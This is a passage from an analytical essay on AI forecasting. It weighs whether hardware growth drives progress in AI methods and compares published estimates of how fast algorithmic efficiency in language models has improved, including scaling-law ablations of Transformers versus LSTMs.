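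Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A conventional processor fetches its data from memory through a single channel and handles instructions one after another, so it soon runs short of data. But each number in the resulting table can be calculated separately, so a chip with many simple units can calculate many of them at once. Graphics processors have that design because drawing images involves similar arithmetic. Researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two conventional cores and four graphics processors.

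AlexNet shows how much computing the old idea needed. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, AlexNet performed about 1,600 times as many multiplications and additions as LeNet, an early convolutional network. That increase took almost 11 doublings of computing performance in 14 years. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law would have provided only seven, a factor of 128. The remaining factor of about 12 had to come from other sources, such as the switch to graphics processors. The added computing helped give AlexNet its lead of about ten percentage points over its rivals in 2012.

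AlexNet needed better hardware, a large collection of labelled photographs and a very efficient program for its processors, all of which had been missing earlier. Hardware is still the best explanation for why a method from 1989 succeeded in 2012 rather than 1992.

The history of backpropagation supports Moravec's argument less well. Different people invented it three times in 25 years, when computers were far too slow to get much out of it. Weak hardware kept people from seeing how valuable the method was, but not from discovering it. Hardware growth can therefore help a forecaster estimate when an existing method will succeed, but the forecaster still has to know which of the many neglected ideas will prove as valuable as backpropagation.

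### General methods overtake hand-built knowledge

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), thinks the history of AI offers a clue about which ideas to expect. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that can use more and more computation, namely search and learning. Researchers tend to overlook them because computing power changes little during a typical project, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method with more computation does better.

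Sutton gave four examples. In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that used search and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did far more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks have replaced programs that researchers wrote to search for edges or simple solid shapes.

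Moravec had described the same change within a single task, reading printed text. Programs became good at it at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached about 10 MIPS. These programs relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He argued that a slow machine needs a carefully handcrafted program, whereas a fast one can weigh so many possibilities that no programmer could set all the parameters by hand.

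Cheaper computing alone would not produce this pattern. Suppose built-in knowledge lets a program reach some result with a tenth of the compute that a general method needs. At the 49% yearly gain in operations per dollar that Epoch AI measured, the general method could match that result for the same money in about six years. But the hand-built program would run on the new machines too, and could stay ahead indefinitely. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that hand-built knowledge stops helping, because it makes programs complicated and the world is too complex for anyone to write down. His examples support this claim, but he chose them to illustrate the lesson.

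Other researchers have looked for the pattern more widely. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which found that the field had adhered strongly to Sutton's principles. It also cites experiments in which general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

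A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to different parts of the work. He pointed out that convolutional networks work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's design and the training procedure, and they add knowledge to the training data by labelling it. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all this work, along with the electricity.

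Brooks is right about the ingenuity, and Sutton partly agrees, since he says that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. Brooks's point matters more to whether methods follow hardware than either man's view of what researchers should do. In each of Sutton's examples, somebody had to invent the general method, such as a statistical model of speech or a way to learn from self-play, before growing compute gave it an advantage.

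Brooks's warning about cost has held up less well. He reported that some chip designers thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, and he doubted that AI could keep relying on more computation. Developers have kept increasing training compute, mostly by spending more money. That spending supports his complaint that only very large companies could afford the work.

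### Cheaper trials

Faster computers also let researchers test more ideas, as Moravec predicted in 1976. On a machine a hundred times slower, each of AlexNet's week-long training runs would have taken almost two years, and few people would have tried a second one.

Trials matter because researchers can seldom predict from theory which change to a network will help. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's note on training models, describes a field full of tacit knowledge, much of which works but has no good theoretical explanation. People can acquire such knowledge only by training models and looking at the results.

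A hundred times more compute gives a hundred times more trials only if the trials stay the same size. Developers have used much of their extra compute to train larger models instead, and a test on a small model is useful only if the result also holds for a large one. The number of informative experiments can therefore grow much more slowly than compute does.

Progress also depends on researchers to think of the experiments. Hanson asked Moravec whether, if computing power sets the pace, a funder should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that costs as much per year as they do, computing gets twice as cheap every year, and the machines become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers to pay for better machines brings that date forward to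 year 19, and keeping only ten brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

His answer treats compute and researchers as complements. It also weakens his original claim, since hardware determines how fast methods advance only while there are enough people to use it. He thought there were enough in 1998, though he had no measurements to show it.

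### Chips influence which methods succeed

Hooker argues that hardware affects the direction of AI progress as well as its speed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her historical example is symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules and a program reasons with them. It dominated research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and she thinks it was popular partly because it suited the programming languages and machines of the time.

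Her more recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on conventional processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, because those chips specialize in multiplying tables of numbers and capsule networks need other operations as well. A researcher who prefers capsules therefore benefits little from the growth in computing power that helps other researchers.

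The economics of chipmaking strengthen the effect. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if customers use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for methods that already have a market, which makes those methods cheaper relative to their rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, warning that chips tuned for Transformers could keep researchers from developing text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps.

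But researchers can also influence chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. This has already happened on a small scale. Researchers found that they could delete many of a network's connections with little harm. Existing chips couldn't exploit the gaps, but by 2020 manufacturers had started to sell chips that could.

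The hardware lottery is good evidence that hardware has a causal effect on methods. It is much less encouraging for anyone trying to forecast methods from a single curve of operations per second, because an additional operation helps some methods more than others. Moravec learned this in 1992, when he spent a sabbatical working on the Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto it and never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop computer.

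Hooker admits that the theory is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have lost to convolutional networks on any hardware.

### What the successes leave out

Almost every example used to support this view is a method that eventually worked. A fair test would also count the times when researchers got suitable hardware and little came of it. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for instance, built computers for logic programming in the 1980s. Symbolic AI therefore had suitable hardware twenty years before neural networks did, yet neural networks overtook it. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of such failures, so we don't know how often extra computing power leads to a better method.

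The delays also vary too much to be useful for forecasting. Trainable programs for reading text appeared almost as soon as ordinary computers were fast enough. Researchers were training neural networks on graphics processors by 2004, but AlexNet came eight years later. In chess, the hardware lagged behind the program. IBM had a complete chess program in 1958, but computers could not search deeply enough to beat the world champion until nearly forty years later.

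"Enough hardware" can also mean either enough to run a finished program or enough to discover it. If Moravec's figures for vision were right, a PDP-10 in 1976 could have analysed a photograph in two days. AlexNet, which could recognise thousands of kinds of object, came 36 years later, because finding and training such a program requires far more computing than running it once.

Hooker has become more sceptical that more compute means better AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she argued that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Dubach repeats two of her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026). Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts),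 outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability across models of different dates. They are weaker evidence about compute, because training a small model on a lot of text can take as much compute as training a large model on a little. The small models are also newer, and developers found the better training methods and data behind them while their supply of compute was growing quickly. The examples therefore fit the view that compute helps people find methods just as well as they fit Hooker's view.

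Even if Sutton is entirely right, his lesson is about which kind of method will succeed, not when somebody will find it. A follower of his in 1990 could have predicted that search and learning would one day beat the best Go players, but could not have worked out that it would take more than 25 years. Sutton wrote only that a breakthrough "eventually arrives". Hanson had told Moravec that a dated forecast would require knowing the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. Moravec had a curve for the machines, but for the number of trials he could offer only an upper limit of about 10^18, his estimate of how many survival experiments evolution had needed to produce human intelligence.

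## The case that methods have a trend of their own

A forecaster may not need the number Moravec lacked. Moore extended his line in 1965 without knowing which inventions would keep it going, and some researchers forecast methods the same way. They measure how fast methods have improved, assume the improvement will continue, and combine this trend with a separate one for computing power.

Hernandez and Brown argued in 2020 that a good model of AI progress should include both growth in compute and improvements in methods, because the gains from each multiply. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows fifteenfold a year. Somebody who tracked only training compute would expect a 625-fold increase after four years, but effective compute would grow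 that much in less than two and a half.

Some forecasters estimate progress in software separately from growth in compute. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) collects estimates of both for a new version of the timeline forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

In some fields, the effects of better programs and better computers are easy to separate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on logical satisfiability, one of the areas Grace studied. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better programs helped about as much as two decades of better computers. A computer from 1999 could never finish training a modern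 language model, so AI researchers compare amounts of training compute instead.

### Two ways to measure it

The simpler way to measure progress in methods is to pick a score, find the least compute any model needed to reach it at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Their copy of AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet, a network from 2019, reached the same accuracy in 4 passes at 0.39 billion. It therefore needed 44 times less compute (90 × 0.77 is about 69, and 4 × 0.39 is about 1.6). At that rate, the compute needed halves every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

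The result depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if Hernandez and Brown had stopped it there, the gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. The choice of target score matters more. An early model can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so later methods seem to save little. But it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard score, and then nearly all the progress seems to come from methods. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the estimated rate of progress on ImageNet could vary about tenfold for this reason.

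The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once, including those that set no record. In its simplest form, the formula is

C = k × ln F + b × (Y − Y₀)

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, Y is its release date in years and Y₀ is the date of the earliest model. k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures how much it rises per year when compute stays the same. For a constant C, ln F falls by b/k each year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(b/k). With b = 0.3 and k = 0.2, that factor is about 4.5 a year. Halving k to 0.1 squares the factor, to about 20. Small errors in estimating k therefore cause large errors in the estimated rate of progress.

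The formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate and that everyone who trains a model in the same year has equally good methods. It also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, which is doubtful because the gains from some methods depend on scale. The date stands in for every kind of improvement, so better data count as better methods.

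### Estimates up to 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate formula of this kind to published image-recognition models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's earlier estimate, on the same collection of images, was 16 months, which is within that interval.

Ho and colleagues then turned to language. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers or other researchers had tested them on one of three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D, and let both terms shrink with time:

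L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

A year of progress in this formula has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(a/α) and D by e^(b/β). The central estimates were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, which give multipliers of 1.06 and 2.46. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the yearly gain is the product of the two multipliers, about 2.6. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The data determine the combined rate reasonably well but provide little information about how it divides between the two terms.

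They also tried about 90 variants of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. As a check, they applied the fixed-score method to three well-known models and got halving times of 6 to 15 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the uncertainty with updated data. The central estimate was still about 3 times a year, but the range was much wider, from 1.5 to 64 times.

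People also often quote this study's estimate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues got this figure by compounding the yearly rate, and warned that they had not seen even a 10,000-fold saving anywhere in their data. They also estimated that training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and that this growth explained 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

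### Estimates since 2023

A test that separated models well in 2020 is now too easy to be useful. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then had to estimate k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a regression on all models at once can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. To avoid this, the researchers looked at families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that differences within a family come from compute alone.

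Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models of each date, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Llama 2 alone gave a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gave 20, because the Llama 3.1 models had gained much less from extra compute, for reasons the researchers could not find. Together, the families' confidence intervals ran from 1 to 50. Fitting the simple formula to all the models gave a factor of 20 a year, and the fixed-score method gave a median of 10, with results from 2 to 400.

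Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, preferred the fixed-score method because it needs fewer assumptions. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten tests, and for every fifth point on the index he fitted a line showing how the compute needed to reach that score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the lines he trusted most gave about 60-fold. The results varied widely between scores, from twofold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at 45.

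A critic commenting on Scher's essay suspected that the results came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their ability. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that point but still called the method unreliable. Their forecasts for the following year were much closer than their argument suggested, with Scher expecting a twentyfold fall and the critic about a thirteenfold one.

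Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. These developers can train on the better model's outputs and already know that the goal is possible, so catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier. His rate is the relevant one for estimating how soon many companies could afford to train a model as good as today's best, but it could be much too high for predicting how much better next year's best model will be.

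In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had worked on both the 2024 study and the common scale of capability, reviewed the estimates in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess was 10 times a year, and he put an 80% chance on the true rate being between 2 and 50.

| Source | Data | Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7 times | Not given |
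| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | Statistical model | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Text, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 tests | Statistical model, k from Llama families | 6 times | 1 to 50 across families |
| Scher | Index of ten tests, 2023–2025 | Fixed score, then judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
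| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All of these except images | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The last three estimates in the table are higher than the first three, but this doesn't show that progress has sped up. The later estimates cover more kinds of training and use different tests, and Scher measured something different from the others.

### Pairs of models

Comparing two models is a cruder test but easier to follow. OpenAI used about the same amount of training compute for GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 16,000 questions. Epoch AI estimated how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, based on how MMLU scores rise with training compute among OpenAI's models that answer without reasoning at length first. The estimate implies that the training compute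 needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 per year between the two releases.

Over five years, a rate of 2 compounds to 32 and a rate of 5 to about 3,000, so even this well-matched pair leaves the total gain uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The rate is probably too low in one respect, because OpenAI's methods were improving along with its compute, and the comparison therefore exaggerates what compute alone would have achieved. Two other factors could make it too high. gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, which uses compute that the training figures leave out, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of a larger model. Still, gpt-oss-20b did not get its higher score from a larger training run.

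An older pair of models suggests a lower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, reports that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it for $73. The essay attributes a factor of about six in this roughly 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold gain, or 1.9 times a year. It credits much of the remainder to better training data and to programs that make fuller use of the chips. For the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer, it suggests a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The rate of 1.9 times a year can be used to forecast how cheap a given ability will become, but a rate closer to 30% is better for forecasting how often people will discover better algorithms.

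### Why the estimates could be wrong

The most serious objection is to the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after small experiments show how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula counts the whole advantage as an effect of data. This makes β too large, and because the yearly gain depends on b/β, the estimated rate of progress is too low.

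The formula can also overestimate the rate if a laboratory with much better methods is able to release the leading model with less data than its rivals. Whitfill simulated both cases using the data sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, with the true rate set at 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5).

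Whitfill had some evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. If the experimental value is right, their estimate of b/β is about nine times too large, and data efficiency would improve by about 10% a year instead of increasing 2.5-fold. Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

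Whitfill described the ninefold figure as a first pass, because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and suspected that it came from the sizes of the models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look much alike. The Llama families give a better answer, because Meta used the same recipe within each family, so differences between laboratories can't distort k. They gave a higher rate than the 2024 study, although they included only twelve models, all from one company. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker later estimated the rate at about 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. The objection is a good reason to distrust the narrow intervals in the older papers, but it does not show that progress was slow.

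Whitfill recommends settling the matter with experiments that assign compute or methods at random. If that isn't possible, researchers could look for cases where a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods, such as a late delivery of chips.

Another gap is post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out, which makes progress look too slow. Later studies include some of its benefits because they test finished models, but laboratories publish little about how much compute it takes, and leaving out that compute makes progress look too fast. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth of the main training run's compute for most of the models he studied, so this error should be small for them.

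Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times more training compute would have. Anthropic has informally put progress in post-training at a factor of 3 a year, without explaining how it reached that number. Anson Ho's guess of a factor of 10 a year is meant to cover post-training as well. But a model that reasons at length also costs more to run. Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, seven and a half months apart, and found that the newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute but was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers.

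Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which would raise scores without making the models as useful as the scores suggest. The researchers behind the common scale checked for this by comparing models' capability on tests that leading laboratories report in their announcements with that on tests the laboratories ignore. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, about a fifth of the roughly 0.55 units that the best models gain each year. Random divisions of the tests often produced differences that large. This is some evidence against blatant tuning, but the ignored tests may still resemble the reported ones. Anson Ho lowers his estimate slightly for this reason.

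Multiplying the two curves can also count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a laboratory that buys more chips but can then use only 40% of their capacity instead of 60%, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, even though the compute curve already counts the new chips at full value. The essay suggests that this may partly explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about 4-fold a year.

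These objections weaken the specific estimates more than the general claim that methods have improved quickly. Across different tests and both approaches, most estimates are 2 times a year or more, faster than the 49% yearly gain in operations per dollar. Only Whitfill's first-pass correction, or a definition that leaves out better data, brings the rate below that. A cautious forecaster could assume 2 times a year and still find that methods matter a great deal.

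### Whether to extend the line

A short record alone is not a reason to reject a trend. Hernandez and Brown noted that Moore's law dates from a time when chips held only 64 transistors, after six doublings, and it went on to predict personal computers and smartphones. Their own record for AlexNet covers between five and six doublings. They also found a much longer trend in programs for a common type of planning problem. On 1,892 such problems, successive programs running on the same hardware doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such programs designed the test, so he had a reason to show fast progress, but the regularity is still impressive.

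The smooth curves for language models are weaker evidence, because the formula behind them assumes a constant rate and would produce a smooth curve even if progress were uneven. To test whether the rate had changed, Ho and colleagues fitted separate rates before and after various dates. They found clearly faster progress from 2017 on and little difference at other dates, but they had too few models to detect a moderate change. They estimated that the Transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues likewise describe long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of design. Averaging over a decade can hide such jumps, but a forecast for the next two years may depend on whether one happens.

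Reasoning models are a recent example of a major change in methods. Even so, someone who extended the trend in overall capability in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, which gives some support to relying on trends over short periods. A test for acceleration on the common scale found that capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, but the same test also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

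The uncertainty compounds over longer periods. If Anson Ho's best guess is right and the rate lasts five years, improvements in methods will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in compute. At the low end of his range the increase is 32-fold, and at the high end it is about 300 million-fold. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases about 3,000-fold in the same time, so the uncertainty about methods is far larger than the expected growth in compute. Adding the trend in methods to a forecast makes it less biased but still leaves it imprecise.

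Hernandez and Brown said they would count gains of only about twofold every five years as a slowdown. They declined to predict whether the trend would last, and were cautious because they thought growing investment was probably important for keeping up the pace. Private investment in AI start-ups had risen from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Progress in chips also took growing resources, and they cited research which found that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In formulas that contain only compute and the date, the date also stands in for the people and money added each year.

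A forecaster can reasonably extend the curves for compute and methods for a year or two while spending keeps rising. Beyond that, the forecast depends on whether methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. If larger runs produced part of the measured progress in methods, the two curves are not independent, and multiplying them would overstate how much progress remains when compute stops growing.

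## How much measured progress in methods comes from using more compute

A method's compute-equivalent gain can rise from year to year even if nobody improves the method, because its advantage over the older method can grow as training runs get larger.

Scaling laws make the effect easy to calculate. Let the part of the error that training can remove be A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. With f(C) again standing for the gain, the two methods match when

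B × (C/f)^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Rearranging gives (C/f)^b = (B/A) × C^a. Taking the b-th root of both sides and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a = b, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute grows, and the new method eventually becomes worse than the old one.

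Suppose the exponent 1 − a/b is 0.35 and the largest training runs each year use 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. The measured gain then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64, each year. Comparing each year's best model with the old method would show 64% annual progress for as long as compute kept growing, although nobody had invented anything since the new method.

### Taking a Transformer apart

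Gundlach and colleagues found an effect of this kind while trying to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a system with an older version and measuring how much worse the system got. Their test system was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than GPT-2. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

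Most parts made little difference. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps saved less than 5%. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its inputs, gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. The largest gains came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation rather than after (1.87) and from replacing an older optimiser, SGD, with AdamW (1.67). The papers that first proposed such improvements usually reported larger gains than later papers did.

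Researchers often multiply gains like these to get a total. To test this method, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four parts reverted at once. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 3.55-fold reduction in compute for the modern version compared with the Retro one, but the actual reduction was 1.33-fold. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the actual gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying improvements that were each measured by removing them from the latest model will therefore overstate the total.

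A gain of 7.9 is also far below 22,000, so they tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The modern Transformer's curve is the scaling law given earlier, in which the avoidable loss falls as 86.2 × C^(−0.093). The LSTM's avoidable loss falls as 39.7 × C^(−0.067), so ten times more compute removes about 14% of it, compared with 19% for the Transformer. On these curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises from about 8 at a loss of 5.3 to about 25 at a loss of 4.4.

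The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The post-2017 improvements tested therefore hardly changed how Transformers respond to scale. The choice of optimiser hardly changed this either.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that the number of parameters grow as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this correction saves from Hoffmann's scaling law rather than from new experiments. Their formula gives a saving of only about 1.2 times at 10^20 operations, but 3.4 times at 10^22 and 7 times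 at 10^23.

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted for two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain by extending their curves to the compute that leading developers used each year and adding estimates from other studies for some methods they could not test. By 2023, the gain over an LSTM was 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. Together they contribute a factor of about 1,300, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year over the eleven years from 2012.

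The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930 times, and Gundlach and colleagues still give that figure in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, with a share of close to 90%. The lower total leaves a factor of about 6.5 in the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained, instead of 3.2. Better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and many small inventions could all be part of it, or the 22,000 may be too high.

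### Progress relative to which method?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method researchers use as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same design every year with more compute. The design is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". They assume that it needs half the compute of an ordinary, "dense" Transformer at every scale. The gain over dense Transformers is therefore twofold every year, so there is no measured progress from year to year. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, although the exponents in the current version of the paper imply about 48% if compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

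Both rates are correct, but only the one for dense Transformers would help someone who already uses Transformers. A forecaster who measures from the LSTM could keep finding rapid progress even if today's models were not getting any more efficient.

The compute-equivalent gain between two methods at a given budget also depends on which method's loss the other has to match. On the fitted curves, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^23 operations using about 650 times less compute, but an LSTM would need nearly 8,000 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^23 operations. The second number is larger because the Transformer reaches a lower loss at that budget, and the two curves are further apart at lower losses.

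Effective compute requires the second kind of comparison. A Transformer with C operations matches an LSTM whose compute is proportional to C^(b/a), or about C^1.39 with these exponents. If actual compute grows fivefold a year, LSTM-equivalent compute grows about 9.3-fold. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that raising the exponent is equivalent to faster growth in compute. Several of them also worked on the LSTM experiments.

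How much this distorts the published estimates depends on how researchers made them. Byrnes imagines a world that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes them larger. He argues that if their advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, the method of Ho and colleagues would show an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not improved since 2018. A commenter on his essay doubted this because the data include many models from after 2018, at different dates and sizes. The commenter argued that if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the method should show no progress.

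Ho and colleagues used the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. Since compute rose over the years they studied, their formula could count the effect of a steeper curve as the effect of time. The commenter would be right about an ideal dataset of only Transformers.

Scale dependence cannot explain every measured gain, however. An unchanged method needs as much compute to reach a given score in 2025 as it did in 2020, so if later Transformers reach a score with less compute than earlier Transformers needed, something other than scale must have improved. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are one such pair, and most of the high estimates for the years since 2023 also compare Transformers with other Transformers.

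### Other methods that may gain with scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a few months before the work on LSTMs. They called a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it gives most of its benefit at large scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each word refers back to only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, such as 1.7 times for the newer encoding of word order.

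Josephson (2025), one of the Chicago researchers, guessed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent methods had supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the gains the team lists would make the share 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the Chicago team classified the methods partly by judgement and took the gains from papers that used different tests.

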